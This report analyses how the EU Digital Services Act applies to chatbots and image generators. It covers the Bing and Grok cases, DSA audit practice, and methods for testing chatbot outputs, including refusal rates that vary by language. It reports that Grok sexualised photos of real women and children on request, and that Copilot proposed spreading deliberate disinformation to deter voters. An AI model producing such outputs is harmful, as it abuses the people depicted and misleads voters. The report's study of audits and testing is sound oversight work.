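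Changes to a chatbot range from a new button colour, which is clearly not critical, to a tool that edits photographs of real people, which very probably is. A less clear case is a new model under an old name, which may look like routine maintenance but can alter every answer the service gives. A provider can ask whether the change makes a new kind of harmful output possible, brings in a more vulnerable group of users, or removes an existing safeguard. If it does any of these, skipping the assessment would be risky.

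A pre-launch assessment can't use complaints or records of real use, because there are none yet. The provider has to rely on other evidence:

1. It can look at what happened with similar products.
2. It can hire people to attack the feature before the public gets it, a practice known as red-teaming.
3. It can release the feature to a small group, set a level of harm at which it will stop, and widen access only if the results stay below that level.

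The third step doesn't replace the other two, because even a limited release is a deployment and the Act requires the assessment before deployment.

### Bing and the 2024 election guidelines

The Commission applied these rules early on to generative AI in Microsoft's search engine Bing. On 14 March 2024 it asked Microsoft about two features, the chatbot "Copilot in Bing" and the image generator "Image Creator by Designer". Microsoft's reply left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted, so in May the Commission sent a legally binding request with a deadline of 27 May, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels step up pressure on Bing over generative AI risks* (2024).

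The Commission suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA over three risks: false answers ("hallucinations"), the viral spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and automated manipulation of the service that could mislead voters. These risks call for different evidence. Testers can find false answers by asking questions. A deepfake does most of its harm after someone posts it elsewhere, so the provider has to consider what happens to images once they leave Bing. Automated manipulation is a way of using the service, and may be visible only in the provider's records. This may be why the Commission insisted on internal documents.

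The timing also mattered because the European Parliament elections were in June. The Commission demanded evidence about a foreseeable effect without having to show first that Bing had misled anyone.

The outcome is unclear. The Commission doesn't appear to have published Microsoft's documents or its own view of them, and none of the three DSA fines it had listed by November 2026 concerns Bing. The lack of a fine doesn't prove that Bing's assessment was adequate. The Commission may have been satisfied, obtained changes informally, or had more urgent cases.

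The request referred to guidelines on elections that the Commission had issued that spring, which remain its most detailed advice on what a generative AI service should do about one systemic risk. They recommend that providers of very large services:

- base AI-generated election information on reliable sources as far as possible, such as the electoral authorities, and make sure that the system quotes its sources correctly;
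- warn users that answers may contain errors and direct them to authoritative information;
- carry out and document red-teaming focused on elections before they release a system;
- set measures of performance, including the factual accuracy of answers about elections, and keep monitoring them;
- make generated images, audio and video detectable, for example with watermarks, and label them clearly.

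The guidelines are not binding, and a provider may choose other measures if they work as well. They are still useful to an auditor because most of the recommended measures leave evidence to check, such as documentation of a red-teaming exercise before the release. The guidelines are vaguer about accuracy because they set no acceptable error rate. A provider could measure its accuracy faithfully, find that it is poor and still dispute whether it has to do more.

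### Grok on X: the image scandal

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which acquired the social network X in March 2025. X has built it into the platform in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can talk to Grok privately in a tab on X. They can also mention its account, @grok, under any post to get a public reply.

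At the end of December 2025, users discovered that Grok would alter photos of real people on request. Requests grew sharply after Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Many users asked the chatbot to undress women in photos, and some asked it to do the same to children.

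The design of the service made this worse. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. A stranger could therefore have someone's picture altered directly beneath their post, where their followers would see the result. An assessment of the image model alone would have missed this part of the risk.

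On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports. The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed such edits then.

#### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

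The best-known number from the scandal, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok generated in 11 days, and used an AI tool to find the sexualised ones. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, or about 0.5%. Applying this share to the total, CCDH estimated 23,338 such images. A spokesperson told the South West Londoner that the sample had been "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*).

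The estimate is based on only 101 images, so it is sensitive to chance. If the sample was random, a standard calculation gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition adds uncertainty because CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised. CCDH also didn't examine the prompts, so the figure doesn't separate altered photographs of real children from wholly invented pictures.

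Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's method doesn't support "at least", because 23,000 is the middle of a range. It also doesn't show that all the images are child sexual abuse material, because an image can meet CCDH's definition without being abuse material in the legal sense.

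A second sample gives a lower rate. Bouchaud manually identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, or 0.15%. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. The two results are hard to compare because Bouchaud's period ended just as the surge in requests was growing, and the definitions differ. For adults, The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts contained sexualised images of women, compared with CCDH's figure of three million images of men, women and children combined.

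Even the lowest of these estimates amounts to thousands of images of young people in less than two weeks, so the dispute over the exact number hardly affects whether the risk was systemic.

#### The proceedings and the missing assessment

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. Earlier that month it had ordered X to keep all internal records about Grok until at least the end of the year, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

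*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) names two possible failures by X. The company may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. It may also have launched those functions without first assessing them separately and sending the report to the Commission. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes this report as something X will now have to produce, but according to the Commission's text, it was due before the launch, and a report written afterwards wouldn't undo the breach.

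X would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, governments have been trying to restrict software that undresses women in photographs since around 2019, when an early app of this kind appeared. A brief look at similar products would have revealed the risk, and a tester could have confirmed it with a few prompts.

The Commission also widened the investigation of X it opened in December 2023 to include the platform's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. According to *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026), the Commission can accept commitments from X, or impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes.

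#### What X's yearly reports left out

Vergnolle examined the three yearly risk assessment reports that X had published by December 2026 and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. The reports did consider child sexual abuse material in general. In one, X called it a "highly adversarial area" but classed its dissemination as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had the risk under control. X also treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform, which does not protect a child who appears in somebody else's picture.

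Whether the omission broke the law depends partly on what "related system" means. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes from the technical and corporate links that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. In either case, X should have assessed it. Yaşar had reached a similar but more cautious view in January, noting that users can open Grok inside X and post its images there directly. If that view is correct, X's duties extend to the model that makes the images, and deleting posts afterwards isn't enough.

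Article 34 refers to related systems without specifying who must own them, so X would gain little by arguing that xAI was a separate company until March 2025. The scandal also happened nine months after the two companies merged. It is less certain whether Article 34 covers the standalone Grok app, which people can use without visiting X.

Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published preliminary findings or a decision on Grok. X's 2025 fine concerned other breaches, including the platform's misleading blue checkmarks, and X is challenging it before the EU's General Court with US government support (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

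Meanwhile, the EU has banned AI tools for undressing people, effective December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are better than vigorously enforcing the rules that already applied to X. That doubt seems justified, at least on timing, because X had a duty to look for this risk before the first image appeared, and almost a year later nobody has ruled on whether it did.

### Answers that are accurate but slanted

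Grok's images were an easy case in one respect, because hardly anyone defends them. The DSA's requirements are much less clear when an answer leans one way but every sentence in it is true. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a city should close its centre to cars. The chatbot gives five correct facts, four of which favour closure, and gives much the same answer to everyone who asks.

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, use "communication bias" to mean that a model's output systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives. They object that the DSA and the AI Act address it only indirectly, through rules made for other purposes, such as removing illegal content. Li and colleagues describe a related fault, the "consensus illusion", in which an answer presents one view of a disputed question, giving the impression that everybody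 agrees. They also warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people may trust a chatbot more and check it less as it makes fewer factual errors, making any remaining slant more influential.

The objection has some merit, because the Commission's election guidelines deal mostly with false information and fake images. A chatbot could follow nearly all of them while consistently favouring one party, and labels and source links wouldn't reveal this bias.

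Yet the text of Article 34 is broader than this practice. The groups on fundamental rights and civic discourse do not require an answer to be false. The fundamental rights group expressly includes freedom of information and media pluralism, and Kuenzler and Schmid themselves list both among the provisions that could apply. The Commission has also accepted that material can do harm through repetition. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it is concerned about the "rabbit hole effect" of a feed that keeps recommending similar videos, many of which would be unobjectionable on their own. A chatbot that gives millions of voters the same one-sided summary could be a risk for a similar reason.

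The comparison with TikTok is limited because the Commission can link repeated videos about weight loss to known mental health dangers, but there is no agreed measure of how balanced an AI system's answer about traffic or taxes should be. Giving every view equal space would be a poor standard where the evidence strongly favours one side, as it does on vaccine safety. Political pressure is also a danger. Kuenzler and Schmid worry that governments could use content rules to push companies towards a favoured agenda, and they would prefer more competition between AI systems and more user control over how they work.

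These worries are a stronger argument against requiring particular answers than against requiring a risk assessment. A provider can study whether its chatbot favours some parties, leaves out common positions or changes its account to please the user, without EU officials deciding what the chatbot should say. It could then show a wider range of sources or tell users that a question is disputed. Because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects, the provider would have to assess the risk of slanted answers even without proof that they had changed an election.

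If a provider finds that its chatbot presents one side's arguments first in 60% of answers, the Act doesn't say whether that is a negative effect on civic discourse or an acceptable imperfection. An auditor could judge whether the provider's method was sound, but would have no legal threshold for judging the 60%.

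## What auditors have checked so far

Nobody has audited ChatGPT under the DSA yet, and its first auditor has until the end of 2027 to report. Audits of other services are the best guide to what that audit might involve. Two yearly rounds are public, covering social networks, marketplaces and two search engines with generative features. Under the audit rules, which explicitly mention chatbots, auditors are expected to test algorithms, but most have concentrated on documents and procedures.

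### What the audit regulation demands

The auditor must first estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each duty. In the audit regulation, the European Commission divides this risk into three parts. "Inherent risk" comes from the service itself and how people use it. "Control risk" is the chance that the provider's own checks miss an error, and "detection risk" is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The auditor must then plan enough work to reach reasonable assurance about the provider's compliance. An auditor could therefore be confident that a chatbot's provider has assessed its risks properly without being confident that the chatbot's next answer will be correct.

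The auditor also needs an audit criterion for each duty. Before the work begins, the provider hands over its past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must define the criteria "on the basis of" this information, a phrase that has caused a serious dispute. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change the conclusion.

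The evidence must be relevant and sufficient, and the auditor must judge it sceptically and find it reliable. If the auditor uses a sample, the provider may not interfere in its selection. The sample has to represent the whole audited period and take account of changes to the service, personalisation, and concerns about groups such as minors and minorities. A week of English conversations would hardly be enough for a chatbot whose model changed twice during the year. The auditor must justify the sample size and sampling method in the report.

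The auditor must always test the provider's internal controls and analyse information about compliance with each duty. Tests of the service itself, including its algorithms, are compulsory only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers them necessary, so an auditor who has no doubts could finish the audit of a chatbot without prompting it. Doubts can arise from the auditor's scepticism, from outside signs such as Commission guidance, or from events during the audit.

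The recitals, which aren't binding, go further. For applications based on large language models, "such as chat functionalities", one recital says the auditor should first assess the provider's controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods. Another recital recommends that auditors independently reproduce the provider's accuracy measurements, and mentions "adversarial testing", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

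### Techniques from financial auditing

The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than financial accounts. Solarova and colleagues list five techniques in the standard that come from financial auditing. The table gives invented examples of these techniques applied to a chatbot.

| Technique | What the auditor does | What it could show about a chatbot | What it would leave open |
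|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | The provider tested election questions before a launch and recorded the errors | Whether the live chatbot still makes those errors |
| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Staff follow the procedure when a user reports a dangerous medical answer | Whether they follow it on other days |
| Inquiry | Questions people inside or outside the company | The company's reasons for not treating a new model as a critical change | Whether those reasons are sound |
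| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | An outside red-teaming firm confirms how many of its attacks succeeded | Attacks that the firm did not try |
| Re-performance | Carries out a procedure again independently | The provider's accuracy test gives a similar score when the auditor runs it | Whether the test asks the right questions |

Re-performance comes closest to what most people would call testing a chatbot. It is harder than recalculating a sum in a company's accounts because a chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the second score will rarely match the first exactly. The auditor has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

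Solarova and colleagues mainly object that these techniques check a system at one moment. This works reasonably well for a bookkeeping procedure, which will normally work tomorrow if it works today, but platform algorithms change all the time. KPMG ran into this problem when it audited the settings that let TikTok users change how videos are recommended. It couldn't determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the audited period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. The same problem would arise with a chatbot whose provider regularly replaces the model, system prompt and filters, unless the provider keeps dated records of each version.

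Solarova and colleagues propose adding automated accounts that imitate users for days or weeks. They would keep the older techniques for duties that can't be checked this way, such as how the compliance department is organised.

### The first round

Nineteen services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that most conclusions on the systemic risk duties were "positive" or "positive with comments". Only X received negative ones. Holznagel read most of the reports and makes five criticisms in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, mainly of the large accounting firms.

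#### Duties under investigation

Holznagel's first criticism is that auditors skipped duties that the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both sets included the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY argued that the investigation might produce significant evidence against the platform that EY had not seen.

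The three firms shared this position. According to Albert, the European Contact Group, an industry coalition they belong to, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. He suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

An auditor may give no conclusion if it can't obtain reasonable assurance, but EY's reason is weak, because somebody else may always hold evidence that an auditor hasn't seen, and EY itself reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits the gaps. The gaps also remove the second opinion on the duties where there is most reason for suspicion. While the Grok investigation is open, an auditor who follows the industry's advice would give no view on whether X assessed Grok's risks properly.

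#### Criteria and tests

Second, Holznagel criticises the audit criteria as hollow. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. For example, Meta considers 72 hours fast enough for handling a user's complaint, and it counts a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY explained what the law required or rejected Meta's reading of it.

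His third criticism is that the auditors did little testing. EY described inspecting a single submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt when somebody reports illegal content. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many reports, use different test accounts and try to get around the platform's measures. He thinks the lack of ambition had consequences. For example, campaign groups had complained that Facebook users who chose a feed without profiling could not make that choice permanent, but EY did not mention this as a problem.

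#### Procedure instead of substance

The fourth criticism concerns the risk assessments. EY looked at how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel saw no sign that EY had formed its own view of those risks. Albert found much the same across the first round, in which auditors checked that a provider had documented its process and linked each risk to a mitigation measure.

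Their recommendations were also mostly about procedure. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all advised clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. They did not name a feature that should have had one. To do so, they would have had to decide what a "critical impact" is.

#### No assurance on algorithms

Holznagel's last criticism is about a statement in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), carried out by EY. EY warned that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely enough, so it declined to give "any form of assurance" on their design, operation and monitoring. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contained similar statements. Holznagel calls this a "white flag" and points out that unreliable algorithms are a reason for an auditor to look more closely.

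EY inspected documentation and code for YouTube's recommender system, which chooses the videos each user sees, and compared the main parameters with YouTube's public description of them. But a reader can't treat a positive conclusion from the audit as a judgement that the system works well. This limitation would matter even more for a chatbot, because an algorithm produces nearly everything the user receives.

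### FTI's audit of X

FTI Consulting, a firm outside the industry coalition, showed in its audit of X that auditors could be stricter under the same rules. The Commission had opened an investigation into X's systemic risk duties in December 2023, but FTI still gave its conclusions on those duties. It found that X had broken two central ones, covering the factors a risk assessment must consider and mitigation measures.

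According to Albert, one reason was that FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a mitigation measure, and FTI objected that it should also have considered the risks that leaving the posts up could create.

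FTI was also more open about its standards. It used specific readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and stated its benchmark.

FTI's audit still did not test what X's algorithms do to users. Albert describes the failures FTI found as procedural and warns that even a more critical audit of this kind can put paperwork ahead of substance. Holznagel notes that X may have complied less than other platforms, which could also partly explain the contrast with other audits.

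X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry coalition, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The law allows a provider to change auditors, and regular changes can even protect independence. But other auditors might see this case as a warning, because FTI lost the work after giving critical conclusions and its replacement left those questions open.

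### Different checks for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that involve algorithms. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY checked that users could find and change the settings | KPMG could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
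| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | EY stated that YouTube separates minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures or method | EY accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | KPMG gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, which left age checks unexamined |
| Do not target advertising using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | EY relied on a list of permitted targeting options that excludes sensitive data | EY noted that contracts make the party controlling the data responsible for its use | KPMG tested whether the system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

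Audit methods vary widely, even within one firm. For recommendations, EY looked at how YouTube's system behaved after settings were changed, but for Facebook and Instagram it checked only whether the settings existed. A setting that is easy to find but has almost no effect could pass the second check.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that the results may reflect the auditors' methods more than real differences between platforms. They also noticed that KPMG openly admitted limits in its TikTok audit and reported worse results, while EY made an unsupported statement about YouTube and reported a positive result. If this pattern is general, it rewards auditors and providers for claiming more certainty than they have.

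The evidence is limited to what auditors reported doing in four reports, read in versions without confidential material. EY may have accuracy figures for YouTube that it didn't publish, but the public can't use them to judge the conclusion or compare YouTube with another service.

The same applies to chatbots. Suppose two providers each claim to protect children from sexual content. One provider's auditor checks that a filter exists, while the other's sends the chatbot a thousand prompts that should trigger the filter and counts the failures. Both auditors could give a "positive" opinion, but only the second would know how often the filter fails.

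### The second round

The second round of reports came out in November 2025, and the results looked better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and compares the conclusions on individual duties with those of the first round:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
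| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. But anyone can check its counts against the published reports, and its analysis includes unflattering findings, such as that many auditors didn't consistently disclose how they had tested each duty.

Its figures still don't prove that the services improved by that much. The three shares add up to 100% in each round, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. For example, X had several negative conclusions from FTI in the first round and none from BDO in the second, partly because BDO gave no conclusion on the disputed duties. That lowers the negative share even if X changed nothing. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before, and one of them, Stripchat, received only positive conclusions.

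The results on systemic risk were much weaker than the average. On the basic duty to assess risks, 32% of the services received a "positive", 45% a "positive with comments" and 5% a "negative", while auditors couldn't reach a conclusion on 18%. The results for mitigation were similar. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective wording of these duties, and reports that auditors wanted better documentation of how providers assess new products and functions. This documentation is likely to be a weak point for any company that frequently changes its chatbot.

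Overall opinions hardly improved. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative one, and a single negative conclusion is enough for that. X received a negative opinion even though it had no negative conclusion on any single duty. KPMG attributes this to the number of Commission investigations, but the audit regulation requires at least one negative conclusion. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations.

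The third round of audits was due in late November 2026, judging by the timetable of the first two. No analysis of those audits seems to have appeared by early December.

### Generative features in Bing and Google Search

Bing's first audit is the closest precedent for an audit of ChatGPT, because Bing already included Copilot and Image Creator. Deloitte carried out the audit, which covered 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. According to the report Microsoft published, 35 requirements applied to Bing. Deloitte found that Bing had met 27 and broken three, and it gave no conclusion on the other five.

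Deloitte gave Bing a "positive with comments" on assessing and reducing systemic risks. To reach this conclusion, it:

- read the risk assessment and checked that it covered the risks and factors listed in the law;
- checked that the risk scores took severity and probability into account, and recalculated them;
- examined Microsoft's procedures for assessing new features before launch;
- checked that Microsoft had matched its mitigation measures to the kinds listed in Article 35, and that its risk scores were lower after mitigation.

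The recalculation is a form of re-performance, but it checks only Microsoft's arithmetic. If Microsoft had scored the risk of false election answers too low, the recalculation would have reproduced the mistake.

In this part of the audit, Copilot and Image Creator appear only in Microsoft's definitions, which cite their terms of use. Deloitte reports no test in which anyone prompted Copilot or Image Creator. The appendix intended for test results, including tests of algorithms, contains none and refers back to the description of procedures. Deloitte also declined to give assurance on Bing's algorithms, in much the same words as EY. The published report is a non-confidential version, so Deloitte may have done more than it shows.

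The lack of reported tests is surprising because Deloitte collected its evidence between February and August 2024, when the Commission sent Microsoft its two requests about Bing's generative features and published its election guidelines. Under the audit regulation, Commission guidance can itself create the reasonable doubts that make testing compulsory. Deloitte said it had examined relevant Commission publications, but it didn't explain in its account of the systemic risk duties why they left no doubts about Copilot.

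Deloitte did test other parts of Bing, by switching personalised recommendations on and off and tracing a sample of advertisements to Bing's public archive. It concluded that one of three personalised recommender systems had lacked an opt-out until the last day of the audited period, a problem Microsoft had identified itself. It also found that the archive didn't name who had paid for an advertisement. Compliance with these duties is fairly easy to judge, since an opt-out either exists or doesn't. To judge the quality of a chatbot's answers, somebody first has to decide how many errors are too many. Deloitte allowed a 5% margin for some figures in Bing's transparency reports, but for the systemic risk duties it marked the materiality threshold as "not applicable".

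Auditors would have had measurements to check. In a later transparency report, Microsoft (2025) describes the filters on Bing's generative features and says that it tracks their precision (the share of blocked items that should have been blocked), their recall (the share of harmful items that they blocked) and their error rate. An auditor could repeat these measurements on a new sample, as the recitals recommend.

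Google Search's second audit, which ran from June 2024 to May 2025, was the first with a generative feature to examine. AI Overviews, its generated summaries, reached a few member states in early 2025 and all except France by October, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). EY, which did both audits, had advised Google in the first to clarify when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, and Google submitted one before launching AI Overviews in the EU, according to *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025). The Commission was still reviewing the feature's compliance in August 2025.

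This is better than what X did with Grok. But the public analyses of the second round don't make clear whether EY judged the quality of that assessment or tested any of the summaries. KPMG mentions artificial intelligence only as a general focus of the year's reports on systemic risk. EY had good reason to check both the assessment and the summaries, because Google dates EY's finished reports to 27 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission confirmed its review.

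### Who decides what the law means

Many of these weaknesses stem from the audit criteria. A table in Deloitte's report on Bing lists Microsoft as responsible for the "Audit Criteria" and Deloitte for the conclusions. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel thinks auditors can't do their job on these terms.

The auditors' position has support in the audit regulation, which requires them to define the criteria using information that includes the provider's benchmarks. If a provider meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has doubts about them, the conclusion is still "positive with comments". On this reading, the Commission expected auditors to start from the provider's definitions and criticise them without replacing them.

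Auditors also have practical reasons to use the provider's definitions. The Commission and the courts have the authority to interpret the DSA, and accounting firms have no special authority to do so. If each firm developed its own reading of "effective" or "critical impact", similar companies could get different results depending on whom they hired. Assurance standards also require suitable criteria for measuring compliance, which the DSA's broad wording often doesn't supply. Publishing the provider's definitions also lets regulators and the public challenge them. Without the audits, outsiders might not have learned about Facebook's limit of seven infringements.

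Holznagel starts from the DSA itself, which the audit regulation only supplements. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, but an auditor who accepts every one of the provider's definitions is assessing compliance with the provider's interpretation of it. Holznagel would let auditors rely on the provider's measurements, but not on its interpretation of the law. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, and sees this as useful because regulators, companies and researchers could learn from competing interpretations.

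The detailed rules on systemic risk also support his view. The auditor must analyse whether the provider identified its risks "appropriately", whether it "correctly" identified the features that need an assessment before launch, and whether its mitigation measures are effective. These questions are hard to answer without an independent idea of what the words mean. The Bing audit is an example, because Microsoft defined "critical impact" as an effect that is "significant or particularly great", which gives an auditor no way to decide whether adding a chatbot to a search engine qualifies. The definition itself needs interpreting, and if the auditor doesn't do it, the provider's judgement stands.

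Whether an auditor accepts the provider's benchmark or interprets the Act could decide the result of a chatbot audit. Suppose a provider considers its safeguards effective if fewer than 2% of all election answers contain an error. Its overall error rate is 1.2%, but its rate in Latvian is 20%. An auditor who accepts the benchmark can reach a positive conclusion, perhaps with a comment about Latvian. An auditor who interprets the Act would notice that the risk assessment must consider linguistic differences, and could reach a negative conclusion if the provider had looked only at the average.

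Holznagel has the better argument on systemic risk, because the audit regulation requires judgements that a provider's definitions can't settle. The auditors' approach is easier to defend for a term like "without undue delay", because 72 hours is a plausible reading and a comment may be enough. The Commission could end much of the uncertainty by revising the audit regulation or supporting common audit standards, both of which Holznagel suggests. It could also investigate a provider whose audit was inadequate. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed even the practice of leaving duties under investigation out of audits.

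Readers of ChatGPT's first audit report will be able to check early on which approach the auditor took, because the audit regulation requires the auditor to attach its contract with the provider. EY and Meta put their clause on legal interpretation in that contract.

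## How to test model outputs

The first DSA auditors mostly checked documents. To find out how a chatbot behaves, someone has to run an output test, which means sending it chosen prompts, recording the answers and measuring a stated property of them. Campaign groups, journalists and academics have published many such tests. Elections are a popular subject because testers can usually check the answers against official sources.

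### The steps of a test

An output test has eight steps, and a tester's choices at each one can change the verdict.

1. State the claim. "ChatGPT is reliable on elections" is too vague to test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) is more specific. According to the company, an American service called Democracy Works now brings registration rules, deadlines and voting locations into ChatGPT "across languages". A tester could turn this into a claim that might fail, for example that ChatGPT gives the correct registration deadline in at least 99% of answers, in Spanish as well as in English. An error rate of 2% would refute this claim but would meet a 95% standard.

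2. Choose the tasks. Finding one deadline is easier than compiling a guide to every race on a ballot. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, asked six chatbots for such guides, using addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time.

3. Write or sample the prompts. Short, well-spelled questions may make a chatbot look better than the questions people really ask, which can contain mistakes and false assumptions.

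4. Fix the account, language, location and interface. The States United Democracy Center, a US non-profit, tested Google's AI answers both in private browsing mode and with accounts that had visited election-sceptical websites, according to CyberScoop. A fresh account makes a test easier to repeat, but an account with a history is closer to what many users have. The interface matters too, because a filter on the chatbot's website may be missing from the API.

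5. Repeat each prompt in separate conversations. If a fault occurs in one answer out of 50, a tester needs about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* describes a 2024 test that collected 107,021 answers to 512 prompts, or about 209 per prompt across all the models. The tester also has to decide whether one bad answer in ten means that the prompt failed or that it has a 10% error rate.

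6. Record everything. This includes the exact prompt, the full answer with its links and notices, the time, the account settings and any version number. An answer about a deadline may be right on Monday and wrong on Friday. If the tester keeps only the grades, nobody can check them when the provider disputes the result.

7. Grade the answers. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed a broader standard that also covered bias and the choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The grading rule alone accounts for the difference.

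8. Report the uncertainty. If 3 answers out of 100 are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the test can't settle whether it is below 5%. This range covers only chance, and not badly chosen prompts or mistaken grades. Platforms' own practice varies. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Snapchat stated a margin of error of 5% for its content samples in its first risk assessment, while YouTube did not give its sample size.

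### AI Forensics' test of election answers

In 2023, the research group AI Forensics found factual errors in about 30% of Copilot's answers to simple election questions. In spring 2024, it worked with the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* and asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for campaign strategies. When asked for a strategy to discourage Dutch people from voting, Copilot suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" about the EU through anonymous channels. Microsoft and Google then made their chatbots refuse election prompts.

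For *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues measured in July 2024 how consistently these refusals worked. They wrote 100 prompts that imitated citizens' questions, half about the European election that June and half about the US election that November. They translated the prompts from English into nine other languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations.

An answer counted as "moderated" if the chatbot refused to respond. Copilot's refusals were easy to detect because the web page displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and marked it differently in its code from a normal answer.

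| System | Prompts | Dates in 2024 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, website | 100 prompts in ten languages, each asked twice (2,000 answers) | 17–18 July | 50% for the European election, 54% for the US election |
| Copilot, website | 20 of these prompts in five languages, with five different names for each election (500 answers) | 17 July | 62–81% depending on the name for the European election, 84–98% for the US election |
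| Gemini, free website | The same 20 prompts in five languages (100 answers) | 16–20 July | 98% |
| ChatGPT, free website | The same 20 prompts in five languages (100 answers) | 16–20 July | None by a separate election filter |
| Three Gemini and eight OpenAI models, API | Ten English requests for campaign strategies and similar advice (110 answers) | 11 July | None |

Copilot's refusal rate depended heavily on the language of the prompt. It refused 90% of prompts about the European election in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian, 72% in French and 58% in Spanish, but only 28% in German and 20–30% in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish. The gap between English and German is too large to be due to chance. Even if the two attempts at each prompt are counted as one observation, the plausible range is roughly 79–96% for English and 17–42% for German.

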